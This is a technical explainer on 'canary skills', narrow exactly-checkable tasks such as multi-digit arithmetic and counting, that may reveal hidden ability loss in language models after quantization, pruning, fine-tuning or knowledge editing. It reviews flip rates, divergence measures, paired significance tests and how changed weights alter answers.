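# Canary skills that reveal hidden damage from fine-tuning and model editing

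## What a canary skill is and what it should warn of

A canary skill is a narrow ability that engineers test after changing a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, because a decline may warn of wider, hidden damage. A program must be able to check the answers exactly. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground, which carbon monoxide overcame before it overcame people. Hidden damage is an unintended loss of ability that the measures normally reported after a weight change do not show.

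In an invented example, a wholesaler runs a language model on its own servers and starts storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. Before release, an engineer repeats two checks. The model scores 68.2% on a broad exam of school and university knowledge, down from 68.4%, and predicts ordinary text about as well as before, so the smaller model goes live. A month later, a clerk notices wrong totals on the orders. For 47 crates at 86 euros, the model writes 4,032 instead of 4,042. Hardly any question on the exam required carrying a digit. Fifty multiplications, which take a minute to run, might have caught the fault on the first day. It is less clear whether they would also have revealed losses outside arithmetic, and the case for canary skills depends on that.

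Privacy researchers use the word "canary" differently, for a made-up record with a known secret that they plant in training data to see whether the model memorises it. Examples are *The Secret Sharer* (2018) and, for fine-tuning, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026). The detector in *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning in a model's internal activity instead of testing a skill.

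### Models, and the ways people change them

A language model reads text as tokens, chunks that may be whole words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, explains that the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, from 12 to more than 100 in current models. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, more from some than from others, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each vector separately. From the last vector, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model writes everything, including arithmetic, by this next-token prediction. The weights are the numbers in the matrices that carry out these steps.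 Many skills use the same matrices, so changing the weights for one purpose can disturb other skills.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, shifting its weights to make the desired outputs more probable. It may change every weight, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. Safety tuning is fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or handle them properly. Any loss of other abilities that comes with it is called the safety tax.

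Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a specific fact. Sequential editing applies many such edits to the same model, one after another. Three common methods all treat a feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, represents a subject such as the Space Needle. Multiplying it by W gives a second vector, the value, which later layers use to produce "Seattle".

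ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced, edits one fact at a time in one matrix in a middle layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", then alters W so that k retrieves v. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", give the update in a simplified form:

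W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edit succeeds. Multiplying W′ by another key gives the old value plus a shift that grows with the overlap between that key and k. The full method reweights the update using statistics from Wikipedia text to keep such side effects small, but it does not remove them.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, a method that inserts thousands of facts at once. It spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights) and trades off storing the new facts against keeping the old ones.

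*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the compromise with a constraint. It collects keys for facts that should not change, typically from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and stacks them in a matrix K₀. Before adding a change Δ to the weights W, it multiplies Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the protected facts keep their values however large the change is. In practice the zero is approximate, because the method treats small eigenvalues (up to 0.01) as zero when it builds P. The protection also extends only as far as the sample does. Suresh and Hariharan point out that it is tied to one snapshot of preserved knowledge. That snapshot is a list of facts and includes no multiplication or counting.

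Quantization has no target. It stores weights, and sometimes the activations computed from them, with fewer bits. According to Barolo, training typically uses 32 or 16 bits per number, and quantization reduces this to 8 or 4. Four bits allow few distinct values. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) examines a format whose nonzero magnitudes run only from 0.5 to 6, with each block of 32 neighbouring numbers sharing one scale factor that stretches or shrinks this range to fit. A 3.3 falls between two of the available values, 3 and 4, and is rounded to 3. One such rounding error is harmless, but a quantized model contains billions of them.

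Pruning removes parts of the model. It can set individual weights to zero, often half of them, or cut out whole layers, so that every token passes through fewer steps of computation.

### What the usual measures test

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) observe in *UniComp* that research on compressed models relies mostly on perplexity and multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The best known of these tests is MMLU, an aggregate benchmark that covers 57 subjects, from school to professional level, and gives one average score. Each question has four options. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage, so blind guessing scores 25% on either test. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and the model must write out the solution.

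Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so it doesn't require a set of test questions. It is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and a higher value means worse predictions. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Real cases resemble the wholesaler's. Von Rad and colleagues quantized LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to 4 bits with a common method called GPTQ. Scores barely changed on MMLU (61.38 to 61.36) and HellaSwag (79.12 to 79.06), but GSM8K fell from 76.8 to 71.6. MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, fell from 30.2 to 19.8, or from 151 solved problems to 99. The model's retention, the share of its original score that it kept, was nearly 100% on MMLU and 66% on MATH-500.

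Perplexity can even improve while a skill decays. *CompressionBench* (2026) tested coding agents on shrinking language models, and in one run perplexity improved from one version to the next while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 72%. *CompressionBench* attributes the mismatch to perplexity being measured on existing text. When a model generates its own text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can go wrong in ways that a fixed text doesn't reveal.

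Researchers usually check a model edit for locality, which means that answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2024) describes a single edit to GPT-2 XL, a small older model, that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edit scored perfectly on locality, but perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275, and accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, fell from 71% to 55%, close to guessing. Here perplexity revealed damage that locality missed, whereas in the CompressionBench run perplexity was the measure that missed the damage. Whether damage counts as hidden therefore depends on which measures people report, so a canary skill has to reveal damage that those measures miss.

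### Five candidate skills

The table gives one made-up item for each of the five skills most often proposed for the purpose, or closely related to those proposals.

| Skill | Sample item | Answer | What has to be exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | What is 347 × 68? | 23,596 | The partial products 20,820 and 2,776, every carry, the final sum |
| Counting | How many a's are there: a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a? | 13 | A running total that takes in every item once |
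| Binding | Ana has the red cup, Ben the blue one, Carla the green one. Ana and Carla swap. Who has the red cup? | Carla | Each pairing of person and cup, before and after the swap |
| Multi-hop reasoning | What is the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo? | The krone | The unstated middle step, Norway, and the fact that follows from it |
| Long-context retrieval | A 200-page text gives the codes of forty lockers, each once. What is the code of locker 12? | 7405 | The right place in the text, and all four digits |

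Binding means keeping track of which attribute or value belongs to which entity in a text. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) defines counting as the ability to map a number word to the size of a set, which is more than reciting the numbers in order. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) explain that a row of identical items is a minimal test of counting because each item adds one to the total but none records it, so a model can't look up the answer in the text.

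Most of these items require several correct intermediate results and give no credit for a near miss. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent. The model then gets the whole answer right 82% of the time. If a weight change lowers the rate per step to 97%, it gets the whole answer right only 54% of the time. On a question that needs just one of those steps, accuracy would fall by only two points, which is easy to miss in an average. Multiple-choice questions hide even more of the damage, because a model that has lost some of its skill can often still tell the best option from three bad ones.

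Retrieval fits this pattern least well. Dai and Fan class it with tasks in which the model needs only one item, which it can find again in the text. The locker question is therefore hard because of the thirty-nine competing codes and the long distance to the right one, not because it takes many steps. If retrieval fails early after a weight change, it probably does so for different reasons than multiplication does.

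Dai and Fan caution that strict pass-or-fail scoring can make a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse, so they fit their measure to the full record of right and wrong answers at every length. A sudden drop in a canary skill may therefore be an effect of the scoring.

### Five requirements for a useful canary

Anyone can write a few hundred such items in an afternoon. For the result to work as an alarm, it should meet five requirements.

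1. It falls early. As the damage grows, with fewer bits per weight or more edits, the canary's score has to drop while most other abilities are still intact. A skill that fails along with everything else only confirms what users have already noticed.

2. It stays still when nothing is wrong. This pulls against the first requirement, because a test sensitive enough to fall early tends to react to trifles as well. Dai and Fan found that one leading model could count a row of a's up to 89 with commas between them, but only up to 19 with section signs. Nobody had touched its weights. A canary therefore needs fixed wording and enough items: with 200 items and a true accuracy of 80%, the luck of which items went into the test already shifts the score by about three points.

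3. It predicts other losses. If arithmetic declines and nothing else does, the arithmetic test has found a fault in arithmetic, which may be worth knowing but is no warning about anything wider. The term for this property is predictive validity, and the fair way to measure it is on models that played no part in choosing the canary.

4. It adds something to cheaper measures. Perplexity is one rival. Others count flips, the cases where the changed model chooses differently from the original, or measure how far the next-token probabilities have moved. There are also small predictors that estimate benchmark scores from a model's internal activity. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tried one on a model whose weights had received two doses of random noise. The true average score went from 0.50 to 0.46 and then to 0.29, while the predictor's estimates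 went from 0.52 to 0.50 and then to 0.46. It got the direction right and badly underestimated the size of the loss. A canary that did no better would be superfluous.

5. It costs little. Engineers who apply thousands of edits to a model cannot run a full set of benchmarks after each one, which is why Yang and colleagues turned to perplexity in the first place, and for their large sweeps they computed it on just 50 sentences. A canary that takes an hour to run has to compete with that.

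## How changed weights become changed answers

The invented wholesaler's model got one digit of the total wrong, writing 4,032 instead of 4,042. Rounding the weights had shifted the scores of the candidate digits enough to rank a wrong digit first, and nothing later in the answer could correct it. Damage can stop at any of these stages, so one measure may look fine while another looks bad.

### From weights to the next token

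A layer multiplies an incoming vector x by a weight matrix W. If a weight change adds ΔW to the matrix, the output becomes Wx + ΔWx. The extra term ΔWx passes into the next layer, which adds an error of its own, and so on up the stack. From the last vector, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit z, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σⱼ e^z(j)

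Under greedy decoding, a common setting in tests, the model always writes the most probable token, which is the one with the highest logit. The larger the margin g, the gap between the original model's two highest logits, the more the logits must shift relative to each other to change that token.

Suppose the model has written "4,0" and only the digits 4 and 3 have a real chance of coming next. Their logits are 6.2 and 5.9, so the margin is 0.3 and the probabilities are 57% and 43%. Quantization lowers the first logit by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. The digit 3 now has a probability of 52%, so the model writes it. If the margin had been 3, the same shift would have lowered the probability of the right digit, 4, from 95% to 93%, and the answer would have stayed the same.

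### Flip rate, total variation and KL divergence

To compare two models token by token, researchers feed both the same text and look at their predictions at each of its T positions. This procedure, teacher forcing, keeps an early mistake from affecting later positions. Write pₜ for the original model's probabilities at position t and qₜ for the changed model's. Three averages then describe how far apart the models are:

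flip rate = (1/T) Σₜ [top token of pₜ ≠ top token of qₜ]

TV = (1/T) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ |pₜ(v) − qₜ(v)|

KL = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )

The bracket in the flip rate is 1 if the top tokens differ and 0 if they agree. Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the original model's probabilities. In the digit example, TV is 0.10 and KL is 0.020. If the logits had shifted twice as far, TV would be twice as large, at 0.20, and KL about four times as large, at 0.079.

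That difference explains why flips grow with the square root of KL. Suppose a weight change moves the logits by a small amount of typical size ε. The margin at each position then moves by some Δg, also proportional to ε. About half of these moves narrow the margin, and a narrowing move causes a flip if it is larger than the margin. Let ρ be the density of margins near zero, or the share of positions per nat that are close to a tie. Then

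flip rate ≈ ½ · ρ · E|Δg|

where E|Δg| is the average size of the move. Flips therefore grow in proportion to ε.

KL is zero when the models agree and positive otherwise, so its minimum lies at ε = 0. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, which leaves a quadratic term as the leading one. At each position, KL is roughly half the variance of the logit shifts, with each token weighted by its probability. So KL grows with ε², ε grows with √KL, and

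flip rate ≈ κ√KL

The factor κ is larger for text with many near-ties. In practice, a method that cuts KL to a quarter only halves the flips.

### How well the relation holds

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) tested this on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The alterations fell into nine families, including several kinds of quantization and pruning, layer removal and random noise. For a given model and kind of text, all nine families lay within about 5.5% of one curve, with exponents close to one half.

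Total variation (TV) gave an even simpler rule, which requires no fitted constant. If 4% of the probability has moved, roughly 4% of the top tokens have changed. The ratio of token flips to TV had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

A ratio near one is expected from a simple case with only two competing tokens. In that case, a small move Δg shifts probability by s(g)·|Δg|, where s(g) is the slope of the logistic curve at margin g. The area under s from zero to infinity is ½, so if margins are evenly spread, the average TV is ½ · ρ · E|Δg|, the same expression as for flips. Real text differs from this case in two ways that largely cancel. Near-ties are more common than wide margins, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain or lose probability, which lowers it.

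KL is harder to compare across texts, because κ varied fourfold across models and texts. This variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. If every token in a text has a KL of 0.01, the root of the average and the average of the roots are both 0.1. If one token in a hundred has a KL of 1 and the rest have a KL of 0, the root of the average is still 0.1, but the average of the roots is only 0.01. GSM8K word problems resemble the second text, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for the divergence. The same KL therefore means fewer flips on GSM8K than on ordinary prose. In pairs of copies measured on different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL 10.8% of the time and the lower TV 1.3% of the time.

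The relation breaks down in several cases. With 2-bit weights, 94 to 100% of top tokens flipped, so flips could no longer grow with √KL, although TV stayed within 25% of its usual reading. Layer removal produced about 5% fewer flips than the common curve predicts. On computer code, the ratio of flips to TV fell to 0.91 for one of three new models. The experiments did not include fine-tuning or knowledge editing, and Almeida Felicio warns against assuming the rule holds for fine-tuning. Both methods push certain outputs in a chosen direction, whereas the explanation above relies on shifts that resemble random noise.

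Even a perfect count of flipped tokens would not show how much skill a model has lost. At a KL of 0.10 on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate, one pruning method lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy by 33.3 points, while another, Wanda, raised it by 4.8. Many flips replace one harmless word with another. A canary skill could help because it registers only the flips that make an answer wrong.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

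For whole answers, a flip usually means a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the count of flips for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They compared quantized models with their 16-bit originals on seven standard tasks. Accuracy mostly changed by no more than two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the count on MMLU by 43%.

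Cohere's Command R+ solved 69.522% of GSM8K's 1,319 arithmetic test problems both before and after 8-bit quantization, yet 12.4% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. It lost 82 correct answers and gained 82 others. An arithmetic canary scored only by accuracy would have shown no change.

Gains largely offset losses, even though a multiple-choice question has one right option and several wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most likely options. For the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. Per 1,000 questions, the original model got about 632 right, and 4-bit quantization turned 32 of those into errors. Of the 368 it got wrong, 49 answers changed, about 24 of them to the right option. Accuracy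 therefore fell by only 0.8 points.

The pattern extends well beyond these models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median share of flipped answers was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen found the same pattern for social bias, with up to 21% of responses switching between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score did not change. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

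Dutta and colleagues think such flips matter even if they cancel out, because a compressed model is supposed to stand in for the original. They also had GPT-4 grade free-form conversations, and among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to get lower grades. But some flips occur even when the weights are unchanged. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran an unaltered 8-billion-weight Llama model, then tried other software and hardware, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores flipped. This can happen because computers round intermediate results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding.

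More flips do not always mean more damage. Two 8-bit versions of that model had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first showed no loss of accuracy, but the second lost 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain. Kübler and colleagues conclude that an alarm should depend on the direction of the flips rather than their number.

### A paired test for losses

Suppose an engineer gives 1,000 questions to a model before and after a weight change. Forty answers go from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 1.5 points, and 6.5% of the answers flip. The 935 questions on which the models agree in score carry no information about which model is better. If the change had done no net harm, each of the 65 flips would be equally likely to go either way, as with a coin toss. McNemar's test, from 1947, measures how far the split departs from that. With b losses and c gains,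 its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 25)² / 65 ≈ 3.46

Chance alone would give a value at least this large about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06). The engineer therefore has weak evidence of damage that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The figure depends somewhat on the version of the test. An exact calculation from the coin-toss model gives about 0.08 if the engineer counts surprising splits in both directions and 0.04 if only losses count. Kübler and colleagues recommend the second, one-sided version because the purpose is to detect degradation. The engineer has to choose the version before seeing the result, because choosing afterward would make false alarms more common.

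Both models answer the same questions, so a paired comparison removes the chance variation from which questions were chosen for the test. Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions discards most of the evidence. If the scores were 70.0% and 68.5%, the unpaired calculation would give a p-value of about 0.47.

A high p-value doesn't show that a model is undamaged, however. Singh treats that as a separate claim, for which the engineer must first name a tolerable difference m. To have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models differ by less than m, the test needs about

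n = 6.18 × d / m²

questions, where d is the share of answers that flip. With d = 0.065 and a tolerance of two points, n is 1,005. For one point it is 4,019. Fifty multiplications can therefore expose a large loss, but they can't certify that arithmetic is intact.

### How small errors build up

If each of n steps succeeds with probability r, and any error makes the answer wrong, the answer is right with probability rⁿ. In the earlier twenty-step example, a drop in per-step reliability from 99.5% to 98% lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 67%.

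Dutta and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. On GSM8K, where the model writes out several steps, quantizing the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 base model to 8 and 4 bits flipped 14% and 18% of the answers. On TriviaQA, which asks for single facts, it flipped 2% and 4%. The researchers attribute the difference to difficulty, since the model got 82% of TriviaQA right and only 55% of GSM8K. Both explanations may be true, and these two tests cannot distinguish between them.

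The formula assumes that steps fail independently, which they often don't. Almeida Felicio found that disagreements between an original model and its compressed copy cluster. When errors are concentrated in a few answers, more of the other answers are free of them. If half of the problems have a step reliability of 99.5% and the other half 96.5%, the average is still 98%, but about 70% of the answers are right instead of 67%.

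The formula is also less accurate when a model corrects itself. If a model corrects half of its errors, a step reliability of 98% works like 99%, and the 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time. The undamaged model improves too, from 90% to 95%, so the gap shrinks from 24 points to 13. Self-correction only helps if the model can revisit earlier steps. A model that must give the product of two numbers at once, with no written working, can't go back and fix a wrong carry.

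There is some direct evidence that answers survive flips. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examines models that fill in many positions of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. It counts flips at positions where the procedure forced the model to settle on a token. Among questions that the full-precision models got right, the 4-bit versions got 0 to 4% wrong when there were no such flips and 28 to 29% wrong when there were five or more, so about seven in ten answers survived five or more flips. Models that write from left to right may behave differently, but rⁿ, where r is the chance that a step contains no fatal error, is best read as a pessimistic estimate.

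### When the answer format makes a skill look fragile

Tests of arithmetic usually require the model to write the answer, whereas tests of knowledge often supply four options. If writing an answer is more easily disrupted than choosing one, arithmetic will look fragile even if the model's underlying arithmetic ability is no more damaged than its knowledge.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested this by putting the same questions in different formats. They pruned half of the 8 billion weights in Qwen3-8B, an open model, using Wanda, which removes weights that are small and receive weak input. The questions came from TyDiQA, a reading test, with 200 in each of nine languages. They used many languages to get enough errors to study, since the same pruning lowered scores by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Every prompt contained the passage with the answer.

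In open generation, the model wrote its own answer. In a middle condition, the prompt listed the right answer and three wrong ones, and the model still wrote its reply. In multiple choice, the model wrote nothing, and the researchers took the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. Because the original model's accuracy differed between formats, the researchers divided each drop by the amount the model could have lost. The normalised drops were 0.21 for open generation, 0.10 for the middle condition and 0.05 for multiple choice. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, a loss of 3.2 of the 65 points between the original model's accuracy and blind guessing.

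The same pattern appears in individual questions. Among those the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model failed to write the answer but still chose it from the list for 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Replacing the wrong options with ones spelled more like the right answer hardly changed the overall rate, so easy wrong options do not explain the pattern.

In these cases, the first token of the right answer had fallen from first place to a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. It was still close to the top, but greedy decoding picks only the top-ranked token. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median rank was 17.

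Other ways of prompting and decoding often recovered the lost accuracy. On 100 questions per language, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. When the researchers drew ten random answers per question and checked whether any was right, the share fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. This scoring is generous, because a user doesn't know which of the ten to believe. But sampling also corrected 30% of the pruned model's failures, compared with about 20% of the original's, so the pruned model's errors were easier to undo. Adding one solved example to the prompt cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5 and in Arabic from 12.5 to 1.0. In Bengali and Telugu, sampling corrected only 12% of failures, so more of the loss in those languages may be genuine.

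The gap between the formats also varied with model size. In the smaller Qwen3 models, which start at 0.6 billion weights, pruning hurt multiple choice at least as much as open generation. These models could no longer recognise many answers, so their multiple-choice scores revealed the damage. Only the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights showed a clear gap. Size alone cannot explain it, because Phi-3-mini, a small model from another family, had a large gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models store the relevant information more redundantly, but they did not test this.

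Part of the gap may come from the scoring. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but true, yet the scoring program marked it wrong because it didn't contain the reference answer. A solved example in the prompt may help partly by showing how precise an answer should be. The study covers only pruning, and because the passage was always present, it tests finding an answer in a text more than recalling a fact. It still shows that the same weight change can look four times as harmful in one format as in another on the same questions.

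### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

After von Rad and colleagues quantized LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model kept its MMLU score but lost a third of its score on MATH-500. Mathematics may be more fragile than knowledge, but the two tests also differ in answer format, number of steps and the original model's accuracy, and any of these differences could produce a gap. Researchers have to rule them out before attributing the gap to the skill.

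Test format is the easiest thing to equalise. Engineers can test both facts and sums with open-ended questions, then test both with multiple choice. The rule for extracting answers also has to stay the same. Singh changed only the program that extracts the final number from a model's GSM8K solutions, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical outputs.

The engineer also needs to control for length, either by choosing tasks with the same number of steps or by estimating the reliability per step, which is the nth root of the accuracy on an n-step task. A fall from 90% to 67% on a 20-step sum then counts as the same amount of damage as a fall from 99.5% to 98% on a one-step question. Scoring only the first token of an arithmetic answer controls for length more strictly, since the model has to write just one token.

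Matching the starting accuracy is necessary but not enough. Imagine two tests on which the original model scores 50%. In one, it is sure of every answer, and half of them are wrong. In the other, nearly every question is a toss-up. A small shift in the logits would change many answers on the second test but none on the first. Kübler and colleagues measured how stable a model's answers were by running an unaltered model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with 12,032 questions. On 5,604 of them, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that 4-bit quantization caused. Researchers could use the same procedure to match two canary skills on their share of borderline questions. But choosing only borderline questions for one skill and not for the others could make almost any skill look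 like a sensitive canary.

Both skills must also be tested on the same altered copies of the model, preferably several. Many quantization methods are tuned on a small sample of text. When Singh compared two such methods on eight combinations of model and test, drawing a new sample reversed the winner in five. The software that runs the model must stay the same too. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured how often two models that choose from fixed options changed their choice. Restarts, different software and different batch sizes changed up to 0.92% of choices, compared with 3.5 to 5.8% for 4-bit quantization. The 8-bit versions changed as little as 0.88%, which is within the range of those disturbances, so tests of a mild weight change should include a rerun of the unaltered model as a control.

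## Arithmetic, counting and bracket matching

Interpretability researchers have worked out much of how language models add by tracing which parts of a network produce an answer. Their results suggest which weight changes should damage arithmetic and which should not.

### How a model adds

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98% right and GPT-J 80.5%. Inside these models, each number has a position on a straight line, which records its rough size, and on four circles. A circle with period T places the number a at the angle 2πa/T. On the circle with period 10, all numbers ending in 7 therefore share one spot. The other circles have periods 2, 5 and 100. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. For 47 + 38, the circle with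 period 10 gives

2π · 47/10 + 2π · 38/10 = 2π · 85/10

This is eight and a half turns, which ends at the spot for numbers ending in 5. The line and the other circles narrow the answer down to 85.

GPT-J adds two numbers in stages. A few attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the numbers to the last token of the prompt. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Twenty of the model's 448 heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect.

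*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines single neurons, the intermediate values inside a feed-forward network, and describes a mechanism that seems less orderly. In the later layers of Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce correct answers. Most of them act as rules of thumb. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, the model answers 158 because many such rules each add a little to that number's logit. The two teams disagree about whether models follow an algorithm, but both find that a few components account for most of the models' arithmetic ability.

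These components have some redundancy. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons of one rule type, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen for their relevance to each problem, brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen arithmetic neurons did much less harm. Plenty of rules also applied to the problems Llama-3-8B got wrong, but they gave the correct number slightly less total support than on problems it got right, which suggests a smaller margin.

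Arithmetic should therefore withstand small errors spread over all neurons better than the loss of a whole stage. Rounding changes many rules slightly, and some of the changes cancel out. Removing layers 14 to 18 from GPT-J would remove the stage that combines the two numbers. This is an inference, because neither team pruned or quantized a model. Both teams used only numbers that fit into a single token, so multiplying larger numbers may work differently. Even for multiplication by 1.5, the circles explained the models' behaviour less well than for addition.

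### Removing whole layers

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed layers from several open models. They first removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested each result on GSM8K, on the programming test HumanEval+ and on the news summarization test XSUM. Removing some layers, such as early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, had little effect. Removing certain others sharply lowered the GSM8K and HumanEval+ scores, while the summaries stayed about as good. These critical layers were in different places in each model.

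Repetitive output, a common problem in pruned models, doesn't explain most of these drops. Qwen and Llama still produced largely fluent text around their sharpest drops. By contrast, Mistral without layer 24 produced rambling text after giving a valid answer, but its accuracy barely fell.

The team then removed about 25% of the layers, which makes a model roughly 1.3 times as fast. One of their methods, Block Influence, removes the layers whose output most resembles their input, on the assumption that these do the least. To repair the damage, they fine-tuned the pruned model on the original model's answers to about 90,000 general prompts. Llama then kept 90% of its score on average across seven multiple-choice tests, including 98% on MMLU. On four tests that require written output, it kept an average of 63%: 76% on GSM8K, 75% on XSUM, and 63% on HumanEval+ and 39% on MBPP+ (both programming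 tests).

The gap between 90% and 63% is partly due to the scoring, because the multiple-choice figure includes the points a model would get by guessing. Subtracting those points from the published scores lowers the average to about 76%. Much of that reduction comes from OpenBookQA, a science test on which the original model scored only nine points better than guessing. Without that test, the adjusted average is about 86%.

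When the same method removed only two layers, Llama kept 93% on GSM8K word problems and 73% on the MBPP programming test, again after fine-tuning, so programming declined before word problems.

### How much training repairs

To give the models a better chance on mathematics, Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned every weight on the original models' solutions to the GSM8K training problems, with eight solutions per problem. Removing eight layers lowered Llama's accuracy on the test problems from 79.3% to 0.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 51.5% at best. Qwen's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% originally, but more than half of its training solutions were wrong. Llama's and Qwen's training solutions were 86% and 94% correct, so bad examples can't explain most of their shortfall.

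However, training can restore more than 51.5%. After the general fine-tuning described above, Llama with a quarter of its layers removed scored 60.1% on GSM8K, even though that training was not aimed at mathematics and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Training Qwen on ten times as many general examples raised its GSM8K retention from 33% to 54%, but lowered its retention on MBPP+ from 40% to 26% and on XSUM from 86% to 72%. Average retention on the four written tests stayed almost the same, at 47% and 48%. A repair can therefore restore performance on word problems while other skills get worse, so a canary made up of word problems may not reveal the remaining damage.

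### Sums without written working

A model can fail a word problem because it misreads the question, plans badly, miscalculates or loses track partway through its answer. To isolate calculation, Shrestha and colleagues used 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, each with three single-digit numbers and a single-digit answer. The model had to answer without writing out any steps. The researchers counted an answer as right if, among the ten digits, the model gave the correct one the highest probability as its next token.

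Removing single layers near the middle of Llama substantially reduced accuracy on these sums, around the same layers whose removal had hurt GSM8K performance. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%, and general fine-tuning raised it to 51.1%. Llama fell much less than the average, starting at 60% and ending at about 50%.

For Qwen, the team also let the model write its answer freely:

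| Qwen2.5-7B | First digit only | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 80% |
| Quarter of layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| After fine-tuning | 74% | 59% |

Accuracy is about 15 points lower with free writing in every row, including the first. Free writing therefore makes these sums harder, but it explains almost none of the damage from pruning, since accuracy fell by nearly the same amount in both formats.

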